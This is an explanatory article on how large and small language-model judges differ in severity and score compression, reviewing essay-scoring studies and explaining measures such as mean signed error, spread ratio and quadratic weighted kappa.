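# Leniency and score compression in language-model judges of different sizes

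## What a judge's score measures: level, spread and agreement

A language-model judge is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, used to score text. AI developers use judges to compare the answers of competing models, and education researchers are trying them on student essays. People can do the same work, but RAND, an American research institute, says the high cost and slow speed of expert grading limit the evaluation of language models at scale.

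Judges range from models that run on a single desktop computer to models that need a data center. One claim is that large models give higher and more widely spread scores, while small ones give scores near the middle of the scale and so underrate good work. Testing this claim takes care because a judge's scores can be too low, too close together or erratic, and the most familiar statistics do not separate these faults.

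### From prompt to score

In pointwise scoring, an evaluator sends the model a prompt that contains one output and asks for a score on a scale. The prompt usually also contains a rubric, meaning the written criteria and a description of the score levels. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 22 models score essays by American school students in this way. Each prompt cast the model as an expert essay rater who must use only the rubric. The official rubric followed, with a description of each score from 1 to 6, then the essay, then a request for one whole-number score. Software held the reply to a fixed format, a number from 1 to 6 and a one-sentence reason. (The alternative is pairwise comparison, where the prompt contains two outputs and the model picks the better one. That gives an order but no level, so leniency in the sense of scoring too high arises only for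 pointwise scores.)

Some rubrics define their scores much more fully than others. A common layout, reproduced in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), gives a one-line description of each score from 1 to 5. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) compared a full rubric with a prompt that gave only the name of the trait and a scale such as 1.0 (Poor) to 5.0 (Excellent). Under the shorter prompt, only the model's training determines what a 3 looks like.

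To tell whether a score is too high or too low, evaluators compare it with a human reference score, which is one person's rating of the same output or the average of several people's ratings. The public dataset SummEval is a typical source. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes it as containing ratings of 1,600 summaries, which 16 summarization systems produced from 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated the summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

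Raters disagree with one another, so such a reference is not the truth about an output. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, therefore reports the reliability of a single human reviewer and of the average of several, and treats those figures as the ceiling for any judge. Some evaluations use no human raters. For one set of conversations, *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) compared small judges with two much larger models, of 120 and 397 billion parameters. Such a comparison cannot show whether large judges match people better, because the reference itself comes from large models.

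### Size, cost and privacy

Judge size means the number of parameters, the numerical weights that a model learns in training. A dense model uses all of them for every token (a word or piece of a word). A mixture-of-experts model activates only some, so it has both a total size and an active size. The open model gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters and activates 5.1 billion per token, while Gemma-4-31B is dense and uses all 31 billion. This makes gpt-oss-120b nearly four times as large as Gemma-4-31B by total parameters but only about one-sixth as large by active parameters. The two models also come from different companies with different training methods, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of size. Comparisons within a model family give cleaner evidence because the judges differ mainly in parameter count. Kucia and colleagues, for example, ran gpt-oss at both 20 and 120 billion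 parameters.

The pull toward small judges starts with money. Laddha and colleagues write the cost of an evaluation as

C = N × (α × prompt length + β × reply length)

where N is the number of outputs, lengths are in tokens, and α and β are the prices per token read and per token written. The figures from Rangel and Davalos show how this works out. Gemma-4-31B read about 1,315 tokens per essay at 20 cents per million and wrote 62 at 40 cents per million, which comes to 29 cents for a thousand essays. Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, cost $7.20 for the same thousand. Most of that paid for its replies, which averaged 1,862 tokens including the reasoning before the score. So price follows verbosity as well as size. Neither sum would trouble a school, but a laboratory that trains a model on a judge's scores makes vastly more calls, and Laddha and colleagues see cost becoming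 a bottleneck above 10,000 outputs.

Privacy can matter more than price, because data rules often prevent schools from sending student writing to an outside company. *aipsy-judge* (2026) describes a judge that rates the psychological safety of chatbot conversations. It has 26 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active, and runs on a single Mac, so the transcripts never leave the machine. A local model also stays the same until its owner changes it, whereas a provider can change or withdraw a hosted model. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) lost access to one of twelve judges midway through the study because its provider withdrew it.

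The choice of judge seems to matter far more on some tasks than on others. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, argues that small judges score as well as large ones if the rubric is explicit. On open-ended examination questions, differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variance in scores and differences between judges for 0.2%. But those rubrics included the official answer. Essays have no official answer, and on essays for a Brazilian national examination, Sunkavalli attributed 16.7% of the variance to the judge.

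### The claim in four parts

Taken apart, the claim about size makes four statements:

1. Larger judges give higher scores on average.
2. Larger judges spread their scores over more of the scale.
3. Larger judges agree better with people.
4. Smaller judges underrate good outputs.

Published papers support the statement about agreement. *Judging the Judges* (2024) concluded that small, cheap models such as Mistral 7B were less effective judges than the best available models, even on simple tasks where people rarely disagree. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) described an existing consensus that larger and more capable judges score more reliably.

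Evidence about a judge's level, spread or agreement is not evidence about the other two. For example, a small judge could score every output a point too high and still rank them all correctly. It could also underrate good outputs, either because it scores everything too low or because it pulls scores toward the middle. In the first case it also underrates weak outputs, while in the second it overrates them.

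### The same faults in human raters

Psychologists described both habits in people about a century ago. Hollingworth's *Experimental Studies in Judgment* (1913) reported that people who reproduced a series of arm movements overestimated the small ones and underestimated the large ones. Hollingworth called this pull toward the middle the central tendency of judgment. In research on personnel ratings, Kingsbury wrote in 1922 of "high-low raters" and of a fear of making distinctions, Kneeland seems to have coined "lenient" in 1929, and Ford added "severe" in 1931 (Saal, Downey and Lahey, *Rating the Ratings*, 1980). The habits persist in company appraisals. Rilke and Sliwka's *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (2026) collected published distributions of ratings on five-point scales and found that managers very rarely use the lowest two grades and give most employees the middle grade or the one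 above it.

Scores can also cluster away from the middle of the scale. Saal and colleagues advise using "central tendency" only for scores that cluster at the midpoint, and "restriction of range" for clustering anywhere on the scale. Language models show both patterns. When Rilke and Sliwka had GPT-5-mini rate the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies one at a time from 1 to 5, 61% received a 3, 37% received a 4, and nobody received a 1. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found judges whose scores clustered near the top of a ten-point scale. Qwen2.5 70B averaged between 7 and 8 even for the rejected response in each pair. A judge compresses scores when it uses less of the scale than human raters do on the same outputs, wherever its scores cluster.

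### A simple model of a judge

A short equation keeps level and spread apart:

score = m + c + b(q − m) + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and q is the output's quality on the human scale. The constant c is negative for a severe judge and positive for a lenient one. The multiplier b sets the compression. At b = 1 the judge separates outputs as widely as people do, and at b = 0 it gives everything the same score apart from noise. If c = −0.5 and b = 0.6, an output with q = 5 gets 3 − 0.5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.7 on average and one with q = 1 gets 1.3, so a four-point difference in quality shrinks to 2.4 points. Scores that cluster near the top, as Qwen2.5 70B's did, correspond to a large positive c with a small b.

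The noise term includes variation from one run to the next, which an evaluator can reduce by repeating the call and averaging the scores. It also includes stable disagreement about particular outputs, which remains after averaging. Sunkavalli had each judge score every essay three times and estimated that run-to-run variation accounted for 7.8% of the total variance in scores and stable disagreement between judges about particular essays accounted for 14.3%.

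The straight line is a simplification, but it is good enough to show what each statistic measures. A severe judge cannot score below the bottom of the scale, so its scores for poor outputs flatten out there, and some judges may compress the top of the scale more than the bottom.

### Four measures

The mean signed error is the average of the judge's score minus the human reference score. It is positive when the judge is lenient and negative when the judge is severe. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) calls this quantity the judge's offset, and Rangel and Davalos call it bias.

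The spread ratio is the standard deviation of the judge's scores divided by the standard deviation of the human scores for the same outputs. Saal and colleagues found that restricted range in employee ratings is usually measured by the standard deviation alone. The spread ratio divides by the human figure because the outputs may really be similar. A ratio below 1 indicates compression. Rangel and Davalos report a ratio of 0.62 for the median model in their study.

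Correlation measures whether judge and human scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and Spearman's uses only the ranks. Neither changes if the judge adds a constant to every score or multiplies every score by a positive number. In terms of the model, correlation does not depend on c, and without noise it does not depend on b either, if b is positive.

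Percentage agreement counts actual matches, but two scorers who both give mostly 3s will often match by chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that on MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbot answers, a judge with 85% raw agreement has a chance-corrected agreement of only about 0.48. Counting near misses as agreement makes the problem worse. In Rangel and Davalos's study, the models came within a point of the human score on 82% to 95% of essays but matched it exactly on only 36% to 49%. Near misses were easy because 85% of the essays had human scores of 2, 3 or 4.

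Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which Cohen introduced in 1968, corrects for chance and also takes account of how far apart two scores lie:

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

K is the number of score levels. Oᵢⱼ is the number of outputs with a human reference score of i and a judge score of j. Eᵢⱼ is the expected number if the judge's scores were shuffled at random among the outputs. The weight w makes a two-point disagreement count four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. According to Rangel and Davalos, operational essay scoring requires at least 0.70.

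### Three invented judges

Suppose people have scored ten outputs from 1 to 5, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Three judges score the same ten, and half points are allowed.

| Output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Shifted judge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
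| Squeezed judge | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Noisy judge | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The shifted judge scores every output one point too low (c = −1, b = 1). The squeezed judge halves each score's distance from 3 (c = 0, b = 0.5). The noisy judge neither shifts nor squeezes the scores, but it is one point too high or too low on eight of the ten outputs.

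| | Mean signed error | Spread ratio | Correlation (Pearson) | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted judge | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Squeezed judge | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Noisy judge | 0.00 | 1.34 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The shifted judge's QWK is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Every score is one point off, so the average squared disagreement is 1, and shuffling the judge's scores among the outputs would raise that average to 3. (The divisor (K − 1)² cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator.) The two averages are 0.25 and 1.25 for the squeezed judge, and 0.8 and 2.8 for the noisy one.

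The shifted and squeezed judges both correlate perfectly with the human scores. That is enough for an evaluator who needs only a ranking, since both put the outputs in exactly the human order, but it is misleading when the score itself matters. If the pass mark is 4, people pass outputs 8, 9 and 10, while the shifted and squeezed judges pass only output 10. The noisy judge passes three, one of them wrongly. *BenGER* makes the same point about German law examinations, where a judge whose strictness differs from that of human graders by a constant amount can correlate highly with them even though its scores are far from theirs. In Sunkavalli's panel, too, judges with similar correlations differed widely in severity. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) prefers the intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability among raters, to Pearson's for judging agreement on grades.

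Evaluators still choose judges by correlation. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses a local 32-billion-parameter judge because its rankings closely matched those of a 70-billion-parameter model and a proprietary one, with Spearman correlations of roughly 0.87 to 0.88. These correlations are good evidence about order, but they don't show whether the three models score at the same level or use the same range of the scale, or whether any of them matches human scores.

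The mean signed error can miss a different problem, compression. It is zero for the squeezed judge because the extra half point on each of four weak outputs cancels the points missing from the three strong ones. In Rangel and Davalos's study, Kimi-K2.6 compressed its scores like the other models, but its mean error was −0.01 on a six-point scale.

QWK responds to all three faults but does not identify them, and here it ranks the squeezed judge highest. Rangel and Davalos warn about exactly this. A model that shifts every score and one that pulls every score toward the middle can reach similar QWK, yet subtracting a constant repairs only the shift. Some algebra shows why compression costs so little. With r for the correlation, k for the spread ratio and d for the mean signed error in units of the human standard deviation, the formula becomes

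QWK = 2rk / (1 + k² + d²)

With perfect order and no offset, a spread ratio (k) of 0.62 still gives a QWK of 0.90. The median model's rank correlation with human scores was 0.53. With that correlation, the same k and no offset, the formula gives a QWK of about 0.47, close to the median of 0.48 that Rangel and Davalos measured. This check is rough because it combines medians across 18 models and uses a rank correlation in place of Pearson's. Still, it suggests that a low QWK mostly reflects disagreement about order and is only weak evidence of compression.

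The spread ratio is also not enough by itself, because noise widens a judge's scores. Noise raises the noisy judge's ratio to 1.34, and enough of it can bring a compressed judge back to a ratio of 1. Multiplying the spread ratio by the correlation removes the effect of noise and recovers b, which is about 1 for the noisy judge (1.34 × 0.75) and 0.5 for the squeezed judge (0.50 × 1.00).

Noise in the human scores exaggerates compression when outputs are sorted by a human score and the judge's average is compared in each group. The outputs with the highest human scores include some whose raters happened to be generous, and any independent scorer, human or machine, will tend to score those lower. Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. Where each essay had two independent raters, Sunkavalli avoided this by sorting on one rater's scores and measuring the judge against the other's.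 Averaging over several raters also helps. It narrows the human spread too, so a judge's spread ratio is higher against an average than against a single rater.

The mean signed error depends on which outputs the evaluator picks. Under the model it equals c + (b − 1)(q̄ − m), where q̄ is the average human score. The squeezed judge looks severe on outputs 8 to 10, where its mean error is −0.67, and lenient on outputs 1 to 4, where it is +0.5. Two judges' average levels are comparable only when both have scored the same outputs.

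## Do larger judges give higher scores?

The most direct test is to compare judges within one model family. Kucia and colleagues, in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, did this with three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) and two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss (20 and 120 billion). The essays came from three public datasets:

- ASAP 2.0 has 24,728 persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, each with one overall score from 1 to 6.
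- ELLIPSE has 6,482 essays by learners of English, with separate scores from 1 to 5 for six traits such as cohesion and grammar.
- DREsS has 8,487 essays, also mainly by learners of English, with scores from 1 to 5 for content, organization and language.

Each judge scored the essays once with the full rubric and once with the short prompt, which gave only the trait names and scale. The models had no training on the task. They ran at temperature 0, which makes a model pick its most probable output, so the scores involve almost no randomness. The mean signed errors were as follows.

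| Judge | ASAP 2.0, short prompt | ASAP 2.0, full rubric | ELLIPSE, short prompt | ELLIPSE, full rubric | DREsS, short prompt | DREsS, full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.66 | −0.44 | −1.04 | −1.16 | −0.64 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.39 | −0.05 | −0.66 | −0.83 | −0.19 | −0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.62 | −0.34 | −1.06 | −1.04 | −0.39 | −0.60 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −1.45 | −1.11 | −1.39 | −1.27 | −1.11 | −1.29 |
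| gpt-oss-120b | −1.47 | −0.68 | −1.57 | −1.49 | −1.33 | −1.49 |

All thirty averages are negative, so judges of every size scored the essays lower than people did. Within the Llama family, the 70B model was the least severe in every column. Its average scores were 0.27 to 0.51 points higher than the 8B model's and 0.20 to 0.40 points higher than the 405B model's. A test of only the 8B and 70B models would have supported, in all six comparisons, the claim that larger judges give higher scores. Kucia and colleagues suggest that the 70B model's near-zero error on ASAP 2.0 reflects its greater capacity, but the 405B results are evidence against that explanation.

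The gpt-oss results depend on the prompt and the dataset. On ASAP 2.0 the larger model was 0.43 points less severe with the full rubric and 0.02 points more severe with the short prompt. On ELLIPSE and DREsS it was more severe under both prompts, by about 0.2 points each time.

Both gpt-oss judges gave lower scores than even the smallest Llama in every column. The companies' different training methods seem a likelier cause than size. Both gpt-oss models activate fewer parameters per token than the 8B Llama, which could explain their lower scores. But if that were the cause, gpt-oss-20b, which activates the fewest, should give the lowest scores, and in five of the six columns it doesn't.

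Averaging over traits also obscures large differences between them. With the short prompt on ELLIPSE, the 70B Llama scored cohesion only 0.12 points below the human raters, but grammar 1.04 below and conventions (such as spelling and punctuation) 1.05 below. On DREsS, it scored content 0.18 points above the human raters. Kucia and colleagues note that their prompts left out the writers' age and first language, which may have led the models to judge learners by a native speaker's standard. They did not test this. They also break the errors down by trait only for the 70B model, so it is unclear whether severity on grammar changes with size.

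### More expensive judges also score low

Older models also graded essays severely. In *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, Kundu and Barbosa (2024) found that ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama both generally gave essays lower scores than human raters did, and that ChatGPT was the more severe.

Higher-priced models can be severe judges too. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch tested a low-priced judge from each of OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on seven sets of graded outputs, including essays, dialogues and long answers, then repeated the test with a higher-priced model from each company. In both runs, all three judges had negative mean errors on six of the seven sets. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because Google's and DeepSeek's higher-priced models were also older than their low-priced ones. Still, if severity were mainly a weakness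 of small models, some of these errors should have turned positive with the higher-priced models.

A judge can appear severe partly because of how the human reference scores were rounded. On the ELLIPSE essays in this study, 46.8% of the human averages fell exactly halfway between two levels and were rounded up. One of the models tested was Perplexity's Decider, a 27-billion-parameter model that returns probabilities over the permitted scores instead of text. Its mean error on ELLIPSE was −0.46 against the rounded scores, −0.23 against the unrounded averages, and almost exactly zero with the halfway cases rounded down. The choice of rounding shifts every judge's mean error by the same amount, so it can change whether a judge counts as severe but not how judges compare with one another.

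### Twelve judges on two sets of essays

Sunkavalli compared many more judges, mostly across families, and fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting data. Twelve judges from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, the Brazilian national exam. ENEM essays are scored out of 1,000, with up to 200 points for each of five competencies. Eleven of the judges also scored 1,400 English essays from ASAP, an older American collection in which two trained raters scored each essay independently.

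The table gives each judge's mean signed error. The ENEM errors are in points, so dividing by ten turns them into percentages of the scale.

| Judge | Price tier | ENEM (points out of 1,000) | ASAP (% of score range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | cheap | +30 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | cheap | −23 | −11.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | cheap | −40 | −21.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | cheap | −55 | −16.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | middle | −56 | −21.7 |
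| Nova Pro | middle | −63 | −16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | middle | −101 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | premium | −127 | −17.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | cheap | −137 | −31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | premium | −147 | −17.8 |
| Nova Lite | cheap | −148 | −21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | middle | −189 | −18.4 |

On ENEM, the judges' average scores for the same essays differed by as much as 219 points. Llama 3.3 70B, a cheap model, was the only lenient judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most severe. On the English essay sets, the judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of the score range, while the two trained raters of each set differed on average by 0.7% to 1.0% of the range.

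The human scores for the ENEM essays come from essay-correction websites, and the dataset has no information about the raters. This makes the zero point uncertain, so Llama 3.3 70B may not have been lenient, but the 219-point gap does not depend on the zero point.

Providers do not publish parameter counts for most of these models, so price is the nearest stand-in for size. On ENEM, the average error was −62 points for the cheap judges, −102 for the middle tier and −137 for the premium tier, so scores fell as price rose, contrary to the claim. On ASAP, they rose slightly with price, with average errors of −20.2%, −18.9% and −17.5% of the range. Each average covers only two to six judges, so a single model can change it a lot.

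A judge's severity on one set of essays is also a poor predictor of its severity on the other. For the eleven judges that scored both, the rank correlation between the two columns of errors is only 0.32. Llama 3.3 70B, the most lenient judge on ENEM, was the seventh most lenient on ASAP. The two sets differ in language, rubric and scale, and rewording a rubric can also change the judges' order of severity. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the order stayed nearly the same (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.89), but rewording the English rubric changed it much more (0.56).

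### Successive versions of the same model

Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same provider. All five pairs differed in severity on ENEM by more than chance would explain:

- Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5: 45 points more lenient
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6: 133 points more severe
- Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6: 19 points more severe
- Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite: 125 points more lenient
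- Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick: 71 points more severe

Severity doesn't change in a consistent direction, even within a single update. Sonnet 4.6 was much more severe than Sonnet 4.5 on the Portuguese essays but about 3 percentage points less severe on the English ones. The provider's software may have changed along with the model, so training may not explain the whole shift.

Amazon's Nova models show that a version change can raise scores more than a move to a higher tier. Nova Pro gave scores 85 points higher than the cheaper Nova Lite on ENEM and also gave higher scores on ASAP, consistent with the claim. But Nova 2 Lite, the next version of the cheaper model, gave higher scores than Nova Pro on both.

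### Evaluations where stronger judges scored lower

Some evaluations are evidence against the claim. In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), 12 language models wrote 420 questions, answered all of them, and scored one another's answers from 1 to 10 without seeing which model had written what. The paper defines a judge's generosity as the average score it gave the other models' answers. Models whose own answers received higher average scores tended to be less generous (r = −0.685).

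This is weaker evidence than the coefficient suggests. With 12 models, an approximate 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.18 to −0.90, and Margalit and colleagues call the result descriptive. The result also concerns the quality of a model's answers rather than its size.

The design also creates a small part of the correlation. Models do not score their own answers, so the best model never scores the best answers. If its answers are one point better than the group's average, the answers it scores are about 0.09 points worse than average. This pushes the correlation in the negative direction even if every judge is equally severe.

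Most of the answers have no human scores, so it is also unclear whether the low scores were too low. A stronger model may give lower scores because it detects more mistakes, in which case its scores would be more accurate than those of the more lenient judges.

In a small coding evaluation in Villmow (2026), *Taming Scylla*, the more expensive judges gave fewer perfect scores. An AI coding agent wrote a "Hello, World!" program under seven configurations, and three Claude 4.5 models scored each result from 0 to 1. Haiku, the cheapest, gave five perfect scores, Sonnet gave four, and Opus, the most expensive, gave none. Opus's scores were all between 0.93 and 0.96. Villmow reports that Opus deducted points for leftover cache files that Haiku overlooked, and considers the perfect scores a mistake because that grade was meant for work that exceeds the task.

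Seven near-perfect solutions to a trivial task are weak evidence, and Villmow warns against firm conclusions. Sunkavalli found the opposite order for the same two models on essays, with Haiku 4.5 more severe than Opus 4.5 by 10 points out of 1,000 on ENEM and by 14% of the score range on ASAP. Only the ASAP gap is large enough to matter.

*Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) also reports judges' average scores, without human scores to compare them with. Five judges scored customer-support conversations from 1 to 5 on each of five criteria, and Gemma-4-31B gave the highest average on all five. A model of 31 billion parameters can therefore be the most lenient judge in a panel, but one panel cannot show whether its leniency comes from its size or its training.

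### Right-or-wrong marking

An older result seems to contradict the essay studies. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur and colleagues asked judges to mark short answers to trivia questions as correct or incorrect, with the accepted answers in the prompt. Nine models each answered 400 questions, and human markers accepted 69.8% of the answers on average. The next table shows how many percentage points above that figure each Llama judge's average was, calculated from the scores in the paper.

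| Judge family | Smallest judge | Middle judge | Largest judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B, 13B, 70B) | +15.2 | +4.6 | +9.7 |
| Llama 3 (8B, 70B) | +13.3 | – | +2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) | +2.7 | – | +1.4 |

All of these judges were lenient, and the smallest in each family was the most lenient. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the gap between sizes had already narrowed to about one point by Llama 3.1. GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest proprietary model in the study, was slightly severe, giving scores 1.2 points below the human markers'.

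Thakur and colleagues describe each judge with two probabilities. The judge gives the right mark with probability P_c. In the remaining cases it falls back on a default and marks the answer "correct" with probability P₊. If h is the share of answers that really are correct, the judge's average exceeds the human average by

(1 − P_c) × (P₊ − h)

For Llama 3.1, P₊ was 0.82 at both sizes, while P_c was 0.77 for the 8B model and 0.88 for the 70B model. With h at about 0.70, the formula gives an excess of 2.8 points for the smaller judge and 1.5 for the larger, close to the 2.7 and 1.4 in the table. So the two judges had equally lenient defaults, but the smaller one used its default more often. Thakur and colleagues conclude that models tend to mark "correct" when in doubt and that small models do so more. Their estimates support the claim about small models only in that small models are in doubt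 more often.

The same two Llama 3.1 models that were lenient on trivia were severe in Kucia and colleagues' essay study. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that a default score raises the average only if it is higher than what the outputs deserve. "Correct" is the top of a two-level scale, so a judge that leans toward it will be lenient whenever a fair share of the answers are wrong. On a scale from 1 to 5, an uncertain judge may fall back on a 2 or a 3, which makes it severe if the human average is higher.

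Defaults probably can't explain average errors of a full point or more, and deductions for small faults may account for some of the rest. In right-or-wrong marking, judges often accept an answer despite a small fault. Human markers were instructed to reject underspecified answers, such as "December" for "December 20", but in an error analysis Llama 3 70B rejected only 23% of such answers and GPT-4 Turbo 34%. On a graded scale, a judge can take off half a point for each weakness it finds. Kundu and Barbosa found that language models reliably detected spelling and grammar mistakes and seemed to lower their scores for them, while human raters often gave long, well-connected essays high scores despite such mistakes. This fits the large negative errors on grammar and conventions in ELLIPSE. The explanation is still an inference from separate studies, none of which varied the number of score levels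 while holding the answers fixed.

### Size compared with family, version, prompt and trait

Essay scores changed less with model size than with some other factors. In Kucia and colleagues' data, changing size within a family moved the average score by at most 0.51 points on a 1-to-5 scale, while replacing Llama 70B with gpt-oss-120b lowered it by 0.63 to 1.15 points. On ELLIPSE with the short prompt, a single model's scores differed by 0.93 points between traits. Version changes in Sunkavalli's study moved scores by up to 13% of the scale, about the same as the largest size effect in Kucia and colleagues' data.

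Changing the prompt can affect scores as much, and whether it raises or lowers them depends on the task. On ASAP 2.0, adding the full rubric raised every judge's average by 0.22 to 0.79 points. On DREsS, it lowered every judge's average by 0.15 to 0.21. Detailed prompts also made judges stricter in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), which tested 60 combinations of model and prompt on a classification task. The judges' leniency rate fell from 81.3% with the basic prompt to 52.4% with the longest one. The choice of model mattered even more. On ambiguous items, two judges with the same setup but different underlying models disagreed 36.5% of the time.

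Giving judges an official answer can remove most of these differences, as with Lin's examination questions, where the choice of judge hardly affected the scores. Even among the 18 open-weight models that Rangel and Davalos compared, some scored essays too high and others too low.

Larger judges do not consistently give higher scores, but medium-sized judges of essays tend to score higher than small ones. Llama 3.1 70B scored higher than the 8B model on all three datasets under both prompts, and Nova Pro scored higher than the first Nova Lite in both languages. The gpt-oss models are an exception, and the pattern does not continue above 70 billion parameters in the only family with a larger model to test.

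The Llama 3.1 8B and 70B results also fit a different rule, that a more capable judge's average score is closer to the human average. Such a judge would give higher scores only where the weaker judge was too severe. The 70B model scored essays higher than the 8B model did but marked fewer trivia answers correct, and both changes brought its average closer to the human one. The 405B model doesn't fit this rule either, since its average was further from the human average than the 70B model's on every essay dataset.

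## Do smaller judges crowd the middle of the scale?

Small judges crowd the middle of the scale when they score essays, but so do the largest ones. Rangel and Davalos had 18 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) score the same random sample of 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0, whose scale runs from 1 to 6. The models ranged in size from gpt-oss-20b, with 20.9 billion parameters, to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion. Each model used the same rubric prompt and scored each essay once, at temperature 0.

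The models gave a 2, 3 or 4 in 97% of cases, compared with 85% for human raters. Of the 72 essays that people scored 5 or 6, the median model scored only 3% that high. Of the 79 essays that people scored 1, the median model gave the same score to 8%. Even for the model that agreed best with people, these figures were only 9% and 21%.

On average, the models gave 4.00 to the essays people scored 6 and 2.15 to those people scored 1, so a five-point gap in human scores shrank to 1.85 points. Regression to the mean explains some of this. Human raters on this dataset agree with one another at a QWK of 0.745, so a second human rater with the same average and spread would give about 5.2 to the essays the first scored 6 and about 1.5 to those the first scored 1. That gap of about 3.7 points is still twice the models' gap.

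The models' scores also gather near the score of a typical essay rather than at the scale's midpoint of 3.5. A straight line through the two averages crosses the human scale at about 2.8, close to the average human score of 2.9.

### Spread and direction of error by model

Rangel and Davalos report the spread ratio only for the median model (0.62), but their other figures allow a rough estimate for each model. QWK equals 1 minus the average squared disagreement divided by the sum of the variance of the human scores, the variance of the judge's scores and the squared mean error. The judge's variance is the only unknown in this formula, so it can be calculated from the other values.

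For example, gpt-oss-20b was one point off on 46.1% of essays and two or more points off on 17.9%, so its average squared disagreement was at least 0.461 + 4 × 0.179, or 1.18. Its QWK was 0.268, so the human variance, the judge's variance and the squared mean error add up to 1.18 / 0.732, or 1.61. Subtracting the human variance (1.13) and the squared mean error (0.24) leaves a variance of 0.24 for the judge. Its standard deviation is then 0.49 points, which is 0.46 times the human standard deviation of 1.06.

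| Judge | Total parameters (billions) | Mean signed error | Estimated spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 | −0.49 | 0.46 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 30 | −0.21 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 | −0.09 | 0.64 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 | −0.38 | 0.44 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 120 | −0.13 | 0.63 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 230 | −0.14 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 | −0.04 | 0.63 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 321 | +0.22 | 0.62 |
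| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 | +0.28 | – |
| MiniMax-M3 | 427 | −0.43 | 0.50 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 550 | −0.43 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 675 | −0.25 | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.1 | 744 | −0.01 | 0.72 |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 | +0.10 | 0.77 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 | +0.11 | 0.54 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1,040 | +0.14 | 0.49 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 1,040 | −0.01 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | +0.28 | 0.60 |

Qwen3.5-397B has no estimate because it returned a valid score for only 22% of the essays. The estimates are slightly low because they count every large disagreement as exactly two points. If 1% of a model's scores were three points off, its ratio would be 0.05 to 0.08 higher. The median estimate is 0.60, close to the published 0.62.

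Every ratio is below 1, and size explains very little of the variation. Across the 17 models, the rank correlation between the estimated ratio and total parameters is about 0.14. The three Nemotron models fit the claim that smaller judges crowd the middle, since their ratios rise with size from 0.53 to 0.63 to 0.82. But the two gpt-oss models have nearly the same ratio, as do the two DeepSeek models, and GLM-5.3 has a narrower spread than the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. A new version can change the ratio as much as a change of size does. The ratio fell from 0.77 for GLM-5.2 to 0.54 for GLM-5.3.

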